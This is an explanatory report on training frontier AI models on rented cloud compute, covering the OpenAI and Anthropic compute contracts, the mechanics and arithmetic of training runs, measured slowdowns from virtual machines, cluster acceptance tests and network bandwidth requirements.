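# Training frontier AI on rented cloud compute, and verifying how rented compute is used

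## What frontier developers rent, and what a training run asks of it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Training one takes thousands of accelerators working on a single job for weeks or months. Accelerators are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) or Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Many of the chips used for training are rented. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, specialist computing providers and, in one of Anthropic's contracts, a rival developer.

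When a developer rents compute, engineers need to know whether machines that another company bought and wired can handle a frontier training run. Renting also gives people outside the developer a reason to ask what the machines did. The provider is the company that rents out the chips, and the customer is the company that uses them. The verifier is whoever must establish what the customer used them for, whether that is the provider, an auditor or a government.

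### What "cloud" can mean

Cloud arrangements differ in three ways, and arguments about "training in the cloud" tend to go wrong by establishing one and assuming the other two. The first is who owns the chips, which may belong to the cloud company, the developer, or a financing vehicle that exists to hold them. The second is whether a hypervisor runs between the customer and the chip. A hypervisor is a program that divides a physical server into virtual machines (VMs), each of which behaves like a separate server. It lets the provider move customers around and keep them apart, but it can slow training somewhat. Without a hypervisor, the customer gets the server itself, known as bare metal. The third is whether the customer shares the fabric, the network of cables, switches and adapters that connects servers. Even a customer with a whole server to itself may share the fabric with other customers.

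The usual forms of rental, from the loosest commitment to the tightest, combine these differently:

- On-demand VMs, which a customer starts and stops by the hour. The provider owns the chips, runs the hypervisor and puts each VM wherever it has room, so two VMs of the same customer may sit far apart on the fabric.
- Reserved VMs. The hypervisor stays, but the provider sets aside a block of connected servers for months or years.
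- Bare metal, by the server or by the block. The provider still owns the hardware and usually still runs the network, while the customer's operating system runs directly on the server.
- A site built for one customer. Mint's *Explained* describes Amazon's Rainier campus as dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models.
- A chip lease. The customer rents the hardware itself and pays somebody to house and run it. Under a plan that it calls Anthropic Direct, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, outside partners supply land, power and operations while Anthropic leases the computing capacity.

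A dedicated cluster is a group of connected servers reserved for one customer, regardless of who owns the servers or whether they run a hypervisor. The same machines can therefore be both dedicated and virtualized.

The biggest departure from the usual arrangement, in which a cloud company rents out its own servers, is in who owns the hardware. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors used other companies' filings to piece together one deal in which a financing vehicle bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. At OpenAI's one-gigawatt site in Milam County, Texas, SB Energy builds and operates the campus, while OpenAI designs the racks, cooling and power and decides how the accelerators connect, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*,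 which draws on reporting by The Information. OpenAI had wanted to build its own data centers but gave up because lenders offered better terms when a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease.

Each additional company involved has some of the evidence about what a machine did. A financier may know little more than which chips it owns. The building's operator can see how much power the chips draw, and the company that runs the network connecting them can see their traffic. Anyone writing a rule for "the cloud provider" has to decide which of these companies it applies to.

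### The contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts are better documented than OpenAI's because Anthropic described its large commitments in the prospectus (Form S-1) it filed in 2026 for a stock-market listing. OpenAI has no public filing of its own, as AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) notes, so information about its contracts comes from suppliers and the press.

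The OpenAI amounts in the table come from a German overview for investors, *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), except for the TensorWave contract. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that contract, and ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* gives its dates. The main source for Anthropic is Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, but *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) has the newer figure for Google. Companies measure these deals in dollars or in electric power; a gigawatt (GW) would supply roughly 750,000 American homes.

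| Customer | Supplier | Size | Dates and terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion, up to 4.5 GW | About five years from 2027 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | Commitment of October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $138 billion | A $38 billion contract, later enlarged by $100 billion |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Three contracts |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | 0.457 GW of AMD accelerators | Six years, first capacity in the first half of 2027 |
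| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110 billion, up to 5 GW | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Anthropic | Google | At least $114.5 billion, or $121.3 billion in the amended filing | April 2026 to July 2033, as first filed |
| Anthropic | Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent for TPUs | Five-year leases, some capacity online in 2026 |
| Anthropic | SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029; either side may leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
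| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |

The rival is SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models. According to the investor site inter.capital, the machines SpaceXAI rents to Anthropic are its Colossus clusters.

These sums are commitments, and some are more binding than others. If Anthropic spends less than its Amazon minimum, it must pay the difference, according to Mint, whereas many of the OpenAI figures are maximums. Power figures can also overstate what is in use. OpenAI announced in the spring of 2026 that it had reached its 10 GW goal in the United States years early, but The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* adds that the company had contracted three of those ten in the previous 90 days. The total therefore almost certainly includes machines that were not yet running, and some may never arrive. Dina (2026), in *Oracle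 says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, reported that Oracle insisted in November that the contract was fully funded. Two weeks later, the German overview cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue, at about $50 billion a year, was almost 20% below plan.

Still, frontier developers do depend on rented machines. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) compares the $482 million that Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with the leases it had signed but that had not yet begun. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations of all kinds had reached $900.9 billion by its amended filing of November 10, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

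### What these arrangements prove

Both companies train frontier models on rented machines. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model came out of the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Stargate is the data-center programme that OpenAI announced with Oracle and SoftBank in early 2025. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes a post in which Nvidia's chief executive identified the hardware as Grace Blackwell NVLink72, a rack that joins 72 GPUs by very fast links. A hundred thousand GPUs would fill about 1,400 such racks.

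When Anthropic announced its agreement with Amazon in April 2026, it said it was using over one million Trainium2 chips (Amazon's own accelerator) to train and serve Claude, and called Amazon's cloud its primary training provider. That total covers all of Anthropic's work on those chips, so it can't be used to work out how many chips any one training run used.

Frontier models can clearly be trained on rented chips, but that doesn't mean they can be trained on a pool of ordinary VMs. The Astra run used a site built around OpenAI's needs, and Rainier serves a single customer. Contracts like these determine who pays for the buildings and who bears the risk, but the machine may look much like one the developer would have built for itself. An on-demand customer has no say in where its VMs are placed and no guarantee about who else is using the network fabric.

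Whether the rented servers run a hypervisor is a separate question, and the announcements help little in answering it. The companies give gigawatts, dollars and dates, but don't describe the software on the servers. Everything above is compatible with a frontier run either inside VMs on a dedicated cluster or on bare metal. Going further requires looking at what training demands of the machines.

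### One training step

A model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters or weights. Training adjusts them, over and over, so that the model predicts its data better. The data come as tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. In each step the accelerators take a batch of tokens and go through the same sequence:

1. Forward pass. They run the tokens through the model's layers, each of which consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, and the model assigns probabilities to what comes next. A formula condenses its errors into one number, the loss.
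2. Backward pass. Going from the last layer to the first, they work out for every parameter how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. This slope is the parameter's gradient.
3. Gradient exchange. Different groups of accelerators have processed different parts of the batch, so they add up their gradients until every group has the same total.
4. Weight update. A program called the optimizer moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The next step starts from the new weights.

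Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters in 128 layers, represents each token internally as a list of 16,384 numbers, and trains on 20 trillion tokens, 16 million per step. Training then takes 1.25 million steps, one after another. No group of accelerators can properly begin a step until the previous update has finished, so a single slow accelerator can hold up all the others.

The model also doesn't fit on one chip. In a common set-up, each parameter takes 16 bytes during training: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and the optimizer's running averages. A model with 400 billion parameters therefore needs 6.4 terabytes, but a current accelerator has a few hundred gigabytes of memory, so engineers have to split the model across chips as well as the data.

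### Four ways to divide the work

Data parallelism copies the model and gives each copy its own share of the batch. Once per step, the copies exchange gradients over the network in an all-reduce, which leaves every copy with the sum of all the gradients. An all-reduce is a collective operation, meaning an exchange in which many accelerators combine or share data. In the usual ring method, each participant sends nearly twice the size of its gradients. A common variant of data parallelism saves memory by splitting the weights and optimizer data among the participants, but they must then fetch weights over the network shortly before each layer needs them.

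Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across accelerators. If eight accelerators each multiply by an eighth of a matrix, they must combine their partial results before the calculation can continue, typically twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. These messages carry activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. In the invented model, with two bytes per number, the activations for 8,192 tokens take up 268 megabytes, and the eight accelerators go through four such exchanges in each of 128 layers. The accelerators mostly sit idle during these exchanges, so engineers keep tensor parallelism inside one server, or one rack of the NVLink72 kind, where links are fastest.

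With pipeline parallelism, consecutive blocks of layers go to different accelerators, as on an assembly line. Each stage sends activations forward to the next stage and later receives gradients back. The same 268 megabytes now cross the network only between neighbouring stages, once in each direction, so slower links are sufficient. However, stages sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains. In the simplest schedule, if a pipeline of *p* stages processes the batch in *m* portions, each stage is idle for (*p* − 1)/(*m* + *p* − 1) of the time. For 8 stages and 32 portions, that is 7/39, or 18%. More sophisticated schedules reduce the idle time but require more messages.

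Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router picks only a few sub-networks ("experts") to process each token. The experts are on different accelerators, so each token's activations must travel to the chosen experts and the results must travel back. At the width above, with eight experts per token, this moves about a quarter of a megabyte out and as much back for every token in every mixture-of-experts layer, and again in the backward pass. Any accelerator may have to send data to any other, a pattern called all-to-all. The traffic also changes with the text, because the router's choices depend on it, and a popular expert can become a bottleneck.

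Large runs combine several of these methods. The invented model could use 8-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and 160 copies, which takes 8 × 16 × 160 = 20,480 accelerators. Each accelerator would hold about 3.1 billion parameters, with 6.25 gigabytes of gradients to share, and would send about 12.5 gigabytes in every gradient exchange. A fabric that handles this exchange well may still handle all-to-all traffic badly, so a provider's claim that its cluster is "fast" means little without knowing how the customer plans to divide the model.

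### Estimating the arithmetic

The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A simple estimate serves both engineers and regulators:

**FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The six comes from the operations performed for each parameter and token during training. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes four, because it needs one set of matrix multiplications for the gradients of the weights and another for the gradients passed to the previous layer. The weight update adds almost nothing, since it happens once per batch, however many tokens the batch contains.

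For the invented model, the estimate is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the parameters that a given token uses. It leaves out part of the computation that relates tokens to one another, a small omission for short texts and a larger one for very long texts.

How long this takes depends on utilization, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that the run uses for the model's own computation:

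**utilization = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) / (accelerators × peak FLOP per second)**

If each accelerator peaks at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about what an Nvidia H100 reaches in 16-bit arithmetic, the 20,480 accelerators could together do 2.05 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At 40% utilization the run lasts about 68 days, with each step taking a little under five seconds. At 30% it lasts about 90 days, so the customer has to rent the whole cluster for three weeks longer to train the same model. Network delays, idle pipeline stages and slow servers all lower utilization.

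"The model's own computation" excludes some of the operations that the chips perform. To save memory, engineers often discard activations after the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. If they recompute all of them, the chips perform roughly 8 operations per parameter and token, compared with the 6 in the formula. A verifier who measured operations on the chips would then get a figure one third higher than the developer's, even if neither had made a mistake.

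### Reinforcement learning

The training described so far is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a fixed body of data. Developers follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model resulted from work on both.

Reinforcement learning alternates between two phases. First the model generates answers to a set of problems, and a test, a person or another model scores them. Then the accelerators update the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, using the same forward pass, backward pass and exchange as before. The updated model writes the next round of answers. Some systems run the two phases in turn on one set of chips, while others run them at the same time on two sets, so that the answers come from a slightly outdated model.

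The phases put very different loads on a cluster. Generation needs only forward passes, about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, but the model writes its tokens one after another and the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, so their utilization is low. Groups of chips working on different answers need to exchange very little data, but they do need the new weights after each update, which take up 800 gigabytes for the invented model at two bytes per weight. Generating one answer of 10,000 tokens takes 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for that model, and training on it takes another 2.4 × 10¹⁶. An answer that the developer discards still uses the first amount, so an estimate that counts only the tokens a model was trained on will be too low.

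From outside, generation also looks very much like serving customers, because the same model writes the same kind of text and only the destination of the output differs. Astra's training made the two even harder to tell apart. OpenAI told reporters that other models had played a significant part in supervising it, and a supervising model also generates text. The two kinds of work may not run on separate machines either. Anthropic describes its computing power in its prospectus as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. Tom's Hardware calculated from the accounts that at most 27% of the computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use. Those figures do not show which chips trained which model, or for how long.

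A developer about to sign a lease needs to know whether the rented cluster is adequate. That depends on the utilization its own model would reach on those servers and that fabric, and on how much of the rental period would be lost to breakdowns. A provider or an auditor may instead need to find out what the cluster was used for, as may a government wondering whether a Chinese firm that rents chips abroad has trained a large model on them. They may start with only a customer's name, the number of chips and the contract dates.

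## Measuring what virtual machines cost in training speed

A hypervisor slows training by up to about 5% if the provider has tuned it well, but a badly configured one can halve the speed of the same hardware. A customer therefore learns very little about training speed from knowing that a cluster is virtualized, and somebody has to measure the slowdown on that cluster.

To isolate the effect of VMs on training speed, a company would train the same model with the same software on the same servers, once inside VMs and once on bare metal. Companies rarely publish such tests. They usually compare VMs in one data center with bare metal in another, so the measured difference also reflects differences in cabling, cooling, software versions and engineering effort.

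### How a hypervisor slows training, and the remedies

Accelerators do most of the arithmetic in a training step, and they can do it without involving the hypervisor. PCIe is the standard connection between a server's processor and its other devices, and PCIe passthrough lets the hypervisor assign a physical accelerator to one VM, whose own driver then operates it directly. The remaining delays from virtualization come from the processor that sends the accelerator instructions and the network that connects it to other accelerators.

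Many of the public details come from Vela, a virtualized training cluster that IBM built from off-the-shelf hardware and mostly open-source software. *Vela* (Mohan, Walkup and colleagues, 2025) describes about two and a half years of building and running the cluster, including many things that went wrong.

Address translation is one source of delay. Programs use their own memory addresses, which the processor converts to real locations using a set of tables, keeping recent results in a small cache. A VM needs a second set of tables because the hypervisor also renumbers the VM's memory. When the cache doesn't hold the result, a lookup that takes four memory reads on a typical bare-metal server can take up to 24 in a VM. The tables map memory in blocks called pages, which are normally 4 kilobytes. Using 2-megabyte pages makes these slow lookups much rarer, because each cached result then covers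 512 times as much memory.

Interrupts, the signals a device sends to get the processor's attention, can also slow a VM, which pauses whenever the hypervisor has to intercept one and pass it on. Newer processors can deliver interrupts straight to the VM, but the hypervisor's software must handle this correctly. On Vela, a bug in that software sometimes lost interrupts from the network cards, and some training steps took several seconds longer than they should have. IBM's engineers fixed it with a patch from a newer version of Linux.

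The VM and the hypervisor usually have to share a network card. Single-root I/O virtualization (SR-IOV) makes one physical card appear as several, so the hypervisor can pass one through to the VM and keep another for itself. The VM's traffic then bypasses the hypervisor's networking software. On Vela, this brought ordinary network traffic to within about 2% of the hardware's limit. But when IBM capped the hypervisor's own traffic on the card, the bandwidth of the VMs' all-reduce operations fell by up to 90%. The cause was a fault in the card's new firmware, which the manufacturer later fixed.

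The hypervisor also needs some processor time. Nvidia's guide to debugging its partners' clusters describes a virtualized H100 cluster that trained Meta's Llama 3 70B model 12% slower than Nvidia's reference system. The hypervisor's housekeeping tasks were running on the same processor cores as the programs that load training data, causing those programs to stall for 50 to 100 milliseconds at a time. Engineers reduced the gap to 3% by giving each group its own cores, keeping programs close to the memory they used and changing a power setting. The power setting alone accounted for about 4 percentage points of the improvement. A bare-metal server can have the same wrong setting, so the whole 12% should not be attributed to the hypervisor.

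A VM can also hide the server's topology, meaning which accelerators, network cards and processor cores are close to one another. Nvidia's library for collective operations, NCCL, uses the topology to choose routes for data. Inside Vela's VMs, NCCL couldn't detect the topology correctly and sent traffic on a detour through the processor. Operators can fix this by building the VM so that its layout matches the physical server's, and giving NCCL a file that describes the connections. On one virtualized cluster of Nvidia B200 accelerators, the file was present in the VM but not in the container, the software package in which the training job ran, so NCCL guessed the layout without giving an error message. Collective operations took two to four times as long as they should have, and training was 13% to 53% slower than Nvidia's reference.

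The last delay is on the path between the accelerator and the network card. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) moves data between the memories of two machines without going through their operating systems. In its most direct form, the network card reads from the accelerator's memory, bypassing the server's main memory. Virtualization slows this transfer because, to keep VMs isolated, servers normally send all traffic between devices through the processor for checking. A feature called address translation services lets the card have an address checked once, store the result and then exchange data directly with the accelerator. On 1,024 of Vela's accelerators, the direct path gave all-reduce about twice the peak bandwidth of RDMA through main memory, and about five times that of ordinary TCP networking.

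Nearly all of these remedies take the hypervisor out of the data's path, so a provider can't rely on it to observe what a customer's accelerators send one another. IBM's engineers found that direct access to hardware could also let a customer crash the hypervisor from inside a VM by writing arbitrary values to the registers of a passed-through device.

### Vela against bare metal

IBM compared training speed in VMs and on bare metal using the same kind of server, though only in small clusters. Each server had eight Nvidia A100 accelerators. *To virtualize or not to virtualize AI Infrastructure*, a short 2023 paper by Seelam, Mohan and colleagues, reports that a translation model trained at 147,000 words per second on one bare-metal server and 140,000 in a VM, a loss of about 5%. In the other tests, the loss ranged from 5% to slightly below zero. VMs were sometimes faster because operators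 typically turn on large pages for VMs but not for bare metal.

Network tuning mattered far more than those few percent. Tuned VMs achieved 2 to 10 times the network performance of VMs with default settings.

Mohan and colleagues later ran the comparison on four servers with 32 accelerators. Training in VMs stayed within about 5% of bare metal as they varied the number of network cards and the communication method. They also trained a 50-billion-parameter model on about 1,500 accelerators, where Vela achieved about 80% of the ideal throughput. The ideal is what the cluster would achieve if adding accelerators never added waiting. A bare-metal cluster of that size would also fall short of it, so the 20% shortfall is not all due to virtualization. IBM published no bare-metal run at that scale, so there is no way to tell how much of the shortfall came from the hypervisor and how much from the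 network.

The small scale of the clean comparison matters because every server has to wait for the slowest one. Suppose a hypervisor stalls each server at random for 100 milliseconds in one step out of a thousand. With four servers, a stall hits about 0.4% of steps, which is too few to notice. The invented run in the previous section used 20,480 accelerators in 2,560 servers, so the chance that at least one server stalls in a given step is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶⁰, or about 92%. With steps of 4.7 seconds, these stalls would make the run about 2% slower.

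### One model 12% slower, another within 3%

How much VMs slow training can depend as much on the model as on the cluster. One of Nvidia's partners used VMs on a GB200 NVL72 system, a rack of 72 accelerators with Nvidia's own Grace processors. When it pre-trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, each step took 12% to 14% longer than on Nvidia's bare-metal reference. Dense models such as Llama 3 70B, which use all their parameters for every token, stayed within 3% of the reference on the same system.

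Nvidia traces the difference to small kernels. A kernel is a program that the processor launches on the accelerator, for example to multiply two matrices. The processor normally prepares the next kernel while the accelerator is still running the previous one. Suppose preparing a kernel takes 5 microseconds, and a hypervisor raises that to 6. If each kernel runs for 500 microseconds, the processor stays far ahead and the extra microsecond makes no difference. If each kernel runs for only 4 microseconds, the accelerator has to wait for the processor every time, and the extra microsecond makes the whole sequence 20% longer. A dense model spends most of its time in large matrix multiplications, but a mixture-of-experts model also has to sort tokens, send them to experts and handle many smaller pieces of work, so it launches many short kernels.

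A recording of the training run showed that the processor was taking unusually long in the parts with tiny kernels. The engineers then tested single processor cores and found their speed nearly identical to the reference system's, so the processors themselves weren't slow. Finally, they recorded the host processor's activity for 30 seconds and found that a single function used 24% of its cycles.

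That function belongs to the unit that translates memory addresses for devices. When a program changes how its memory is mapped, this unit must discard the old cached translations. On bare metal, the operating system sends the command to do this directly to the unit. In the partner's VMs, each command interrupted the VM and went to the hypervisor, which put all of them through one queue, so the processor cores had to wait for each other.

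Grace processors can give each VM its own command queue, but the partner hadn't enabled this feature, which needs support in both the Linux kernel and the hypervisor. After the partner turned it on, the function was no longer at the top of the recording, and DeepSeek-V3's step time came within Nvidia's tolerance. According to Nvidia's summary, the change recovered about 12%, nearly the whole gap.

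The usual evidence that VMs slow training very little comes from dense models, in which the fault would have been almost undetectable, so a result for Llama is a poor guide for a developer training a mixture-of-experts model. However, software is reducing the problem. In a post on its 2026 benchmark results, Nvidia describes recording all the kernels of a step in advance, so that the accelerator can run them without waiting for the processor. This used to be difficult for many mixture-of-experts models because the amount of work for each expert changes from step to step. Together with merging small kernels into larger ones, it made DeepSeek-V3 more than 8% faster. Recording the kernels should also reduce how much a hypervisor slows these models, since the processor has less to do during each step.

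The batch size has a similar effect. dstack's *Benchmarking AMD GPUs* compared a VM with bare metal on a single AMD accelerator, using hardware from a company that rents out both. Bare metal was slightly faster with small batches, which needed the processor more often, and the VM was slightly faster with larger ones. The result fits the same explanation, but the test used only one accelerator and a very small model, so it is little guide to how much a VM would slow frontier training.

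### Results from larger clusters

The best evidence for thousands of accelerators comes from MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Participants train a given model to a given accuracy, and the consortium publishes how long they took. In November 2023, Microsoft trained a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters on its Azure cloud, using 10,752 H100s in 1,344 VMs. According to Microsoft's *Azure sets a scale record in large language model training*, this took 2% longer than Nvidia's bare-metal run on the same number of H100s, which finished in 3.92 minutes.

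A difference of 2% on 1,344 VMs is strong evidence that small stalls don't have to add up to a large loss. But the two runs took place on different clusters, so a better network could have offset a slower hypervisor, or the reverse. Both runs were also very short. Salvator notes in *Acing the Test* that Nvidia's covered only a billion tokens. GPT-3 is also a dense model, so the result may not carry over to sparse models.

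Microsoft later ran Nvidia's standard training tests on 8 to 1,024 H100s in Azure VMs, using eight models at two levels of numerical precision, and called the results comparable to Nvidia's published figures. The step time for Llama 3.1 70B rose by about 2% between 64 and 1,024 GPUs. This small rise suggests that the network scaled well, but it doesn't show how much the hypervisor slowed training, because the hypervisor was present at both sizes.

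The 2026 round of MLPerf, version 6.0, included mixture-of-experts models. Nebius, a cloud company that rents out virtual instances, trained GPT-OSS 20B on 72 GB300 accelerators in 18.20 minutes, while the fastest participant took 18.05. Nebius' *MLPerf® Training 6.0* puts its three results with 72 accelerators within 0.8% to 3.1% of the fastest. With eight B300 accelerators, Nebius had the fastest of 12 entries on the same model. These times don't show whether Nebius would have been faster without a hypervisor, but it was clearly competitive with the fastest participants while using one.

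Azure's much larger run in the same round trained Llama 3.1 405B, another dense model, on 8,192 GB200 accelerators in just over seven minutes. *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026) calls this the best result so far on that test. The result alone doesn't show how much a VM slows training.

Gaps of a few percent also appear between clusters that run without a hypervisor. AMD reports that its partners' results on two language models came within 6% of its own. Nvidia routinely finds gaps of 8% to 12% between partners' clusters and its reference systems, even with identical accelerators. A 3% difference between two companies' clusters is therefore too small to attribute to virtualization.

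Nvidia also awards a label, Exemplar Cloud, to providers whose clusters reach 95% of its reference throughput on a set of training tests. Providers can meet this threshold with or without VMs. Nebius earned the label with VMs on GB300s, and Oracle earned it with a bare-metal product on GB200s, according to Oracle's *OCI achieves NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud NVIDIA GB200*. But according to the provider Nscale, Nvidia requires only three sets of runs and counts the fastest. Nscale ran the tests eight times across all 64 racks of its site and passed every time, which gives customers a better idea of everyday performance.

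Sellers of bare metal sometimes say that virtualization slows training by 15% to 25%. They have a reason to make the loss sound large, and the comparisons above don't support that figure for a tuned cluster. CoreWeave's *MLPerf Results* gives no number, but promises "blazing fast bare-metal performance" and contrasts the company with general-purpose clouds. Losses of 15% to 25% can happen, as the B200 cluster with its missing file shows, but a seller who presents them as typical of VMs should be able to name the model, the number of accelerators, and the settings used for both the VM and bare-metal runs.

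### An acceptance test

A customer can find most of these faults before a long run begins, or even before accepting the cluster. Checking first matters because a broken server is much easier to find when tested alone than in a job with thousands of others.

1. Test every server alone. Microsoft's engineers checked the accelerators for memory errors, measured the connections inside each server and made sure that the network cards all had the same firmware. They also ran heavy matrix multiplications for 15 minutes to see whether any accelerator overheated and slowed down, and replaced the servers that failed. On a virtualized cluster, the customer should also ask for proof that large pages and, on Grace processors, the VM's own command queue are enabled.
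2. Run collective operations across the whole cluster. The messages should be as large as those that the customer's model will send, and the test should run inside the same container as the training job. On the B200 cluster, the test passed outside the container and training was still slow. If the bandwidth is too low, engineers can test one half of the cluster at a time, and then halves of the slow half, until they find the servers responsible.
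3. Train the customer's own model and compare its step time with a reference. The model, batch size, numerical precision and software versions must match, and the run should use as many accelerators as the customer can get. Engineers should look at the slowest steps as well as the average, since lost interrupts and stalled programs show up there first.

None of these stages can replace the others. On one GB300 cluster that Nvidia examined, single servers performed well, but a network setting caused a 31% gap in training on 512 accelerators. The GB200 cluster would have passed the third stage if tested with Llama 3 70B but failed it if tested with DeepSeek-V3.

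Comparing the result with Nvidia's published step times tells the customer whether the cluster is as fast as it should be, which is usually enough to decide whether to accept it. To isolate the slowdown caused by the hypervisor, the provider would have to restart some of the same servers as bare metal and repeat the run. Even a few dozen servers would help settle a dispute over price. If the VM uses confidential computing, which protects its data from the provider, the test must run with it turned on, because it adds its own overhead.

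### What the difference does to a 90-day run

If every step takes a fraction *x* longer and nothing else changes, a *T*-day run takes *T* × (1 + *x*) days. A 3% increase extends a 90-day run to 92.7 days, which adds 1.3 million accelerator-hours on 20,480 accelerators. A 12% increase extends it to 100.8 days and adds 5.3 million accelerator-hours.

Step time is inversely proportional to throughput, so a given percentage drop in throughput lengthens a run by a larger percentage. A run that takes 90 days at reference throughput would take 90 / 0.95 = 94.7 days on a cluster that only just meets Nvidia's threshold of 95%. At the B200 cluster's worst result, 53% below the reference, it would take 191 days.

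The delay also depends on how soon engineers find and fix the fault. If steps take 12% longer and engineers completely fix the fault after a week, the run finishes less than a day late. If they need until day 50, it finishes more than five days late. A few days of testing before the run are therefore worthwhile if engineers would otherwise find a 12% fault only halfway through.

If training steps take 3% longer in VMs, a customer breaks even by paying 3% more per hour for bare metal. A customer who pays 15% more needs a reason other than speed.

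## Judging whether the network is fast enough

A network is fast enough for a training run if the accelerators rarely have to wait for it. A customer can estimate the waiting time before signing a lease from the size of the model, the number of copies of the model and the bandwidth that the provider promises for each accelerator. It is harder to know whether the cluster will deliver that bandwidth when thousands of accelerators send data at once. Two clusters with the same promised bandwidth can train models at very different speeds.

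### Inside the server and between servers

Accelerators exchange data over two networks, one much faster than the other. Short links such as NVLink connect the accelerators inside a server or a rack, and the fabric connects the servers and racks. An H100 can send about 450 gigabytes per second to the other accelerators in its server. Outside the server, it usually sends data through one network card of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), which is 50 gigabytes per second, about a ninth as much.

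*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) says the fast local links reach about 10 metres, while a single link in the fabric may be 150 metres long. It also describes a third network, the frontend, which carries ordinary data-center traffic. Meta uses its frontend to load training data and save checkpoints, and built a separate fabric for training (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024, *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale*).

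The bandwidth a provider advertises could be for any of these networks, or it could be the total for a whole server. A server with eight accelerators and eight 400 Gb/s network cards has 3,200 Gb/s in total, but only 400 Gb/s per accelerator. The customer should ask for the fabric bandwidth per accelerator, because the calculation below depends on it.

### How long the gradient exchange takes

In a ring all-reduce, *n* accelerators pass data around a circle, and each splits its gradients into *n* pieces. In every round, each accelerator sends one piece to the next, which adds its own values. After *n* − 1 rounds, each accelerator has the finished sum for one piece. Another *n* − 1 rounds pass the finished pieces around until everyone has all of them. Each round moves 1/*n* of the data, so the whole exchange takes:

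**time = 2 × (*n* − 1)/*n* × data / bandwidth**

The data is the size of the gradients on one accelerator, and the bandwidth is how much data that accelerator can send per second. The first part of the formula never exceeds 2, however many accelerators are in the ring.

The invented model from the first section has 400 billion parameters and processes 16 million tokens per step. If it trains on 16,384 accelerators, arranged as 128 copies of the model with 128 accelerators each, every accelerator holds 3.125 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient, each accelerator has 6.25 gigabytes to exchange with its counterparts in the other 127 copies. To do this, it sends 2 × 127/128 × 6.25 = 12.4 gigabytes, or 99 gigabits, which takes 0.25 seconds at 400 Gb/s, 1 second at 100 Gb/s and 10 seconds at 10 Gb/s.

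Each step requires 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.6 × 10⁷) = 3.84 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If each accelerator achieves 400 trillion FLOP per second, the computation takes 5.9 seconds. So 400 Gb/s looks easily fast enough for this exchange, and 10 Gb/s is far too slow. Doubling the number of copies without enlarging the batch would halve the computation time to 2.9 seconds, but the exchange would take as long as before, which is one reason larger clusters need better networks.

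The formula ignores the delay before each message arrives. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, measured a delay of 6.5 microseconds for a tiny message that crossed the upper tier of switches on a cluster of Nvidia GB200s. Such delays would add less than 2 milliseconds over the 254 rounds of this exchange, but they matter much more for small messages.

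More seriously, the formula assumes that every connection has the same bandwidth. If one connection in a ring runs at only 25 Gb/s, that ring takes about 4 seconds, and the other 16,256 accelerators can't complete the step until it finishes. The slow connection would barely lower the cluster's average bandwidth.

### What computation can hide

The accelerators can start exchanging gradients before they finish computing. The backward pass produces the gradients of the last layers first, so the network can carry those while the accelerators work on earlier layers. The backward pass takes about two thirds of the computation time, or 3.9 seconds here. If the exchange could run throughout the backward pass, the accelerators would spend almost no time waiting, even on a 100 Gb/s network.

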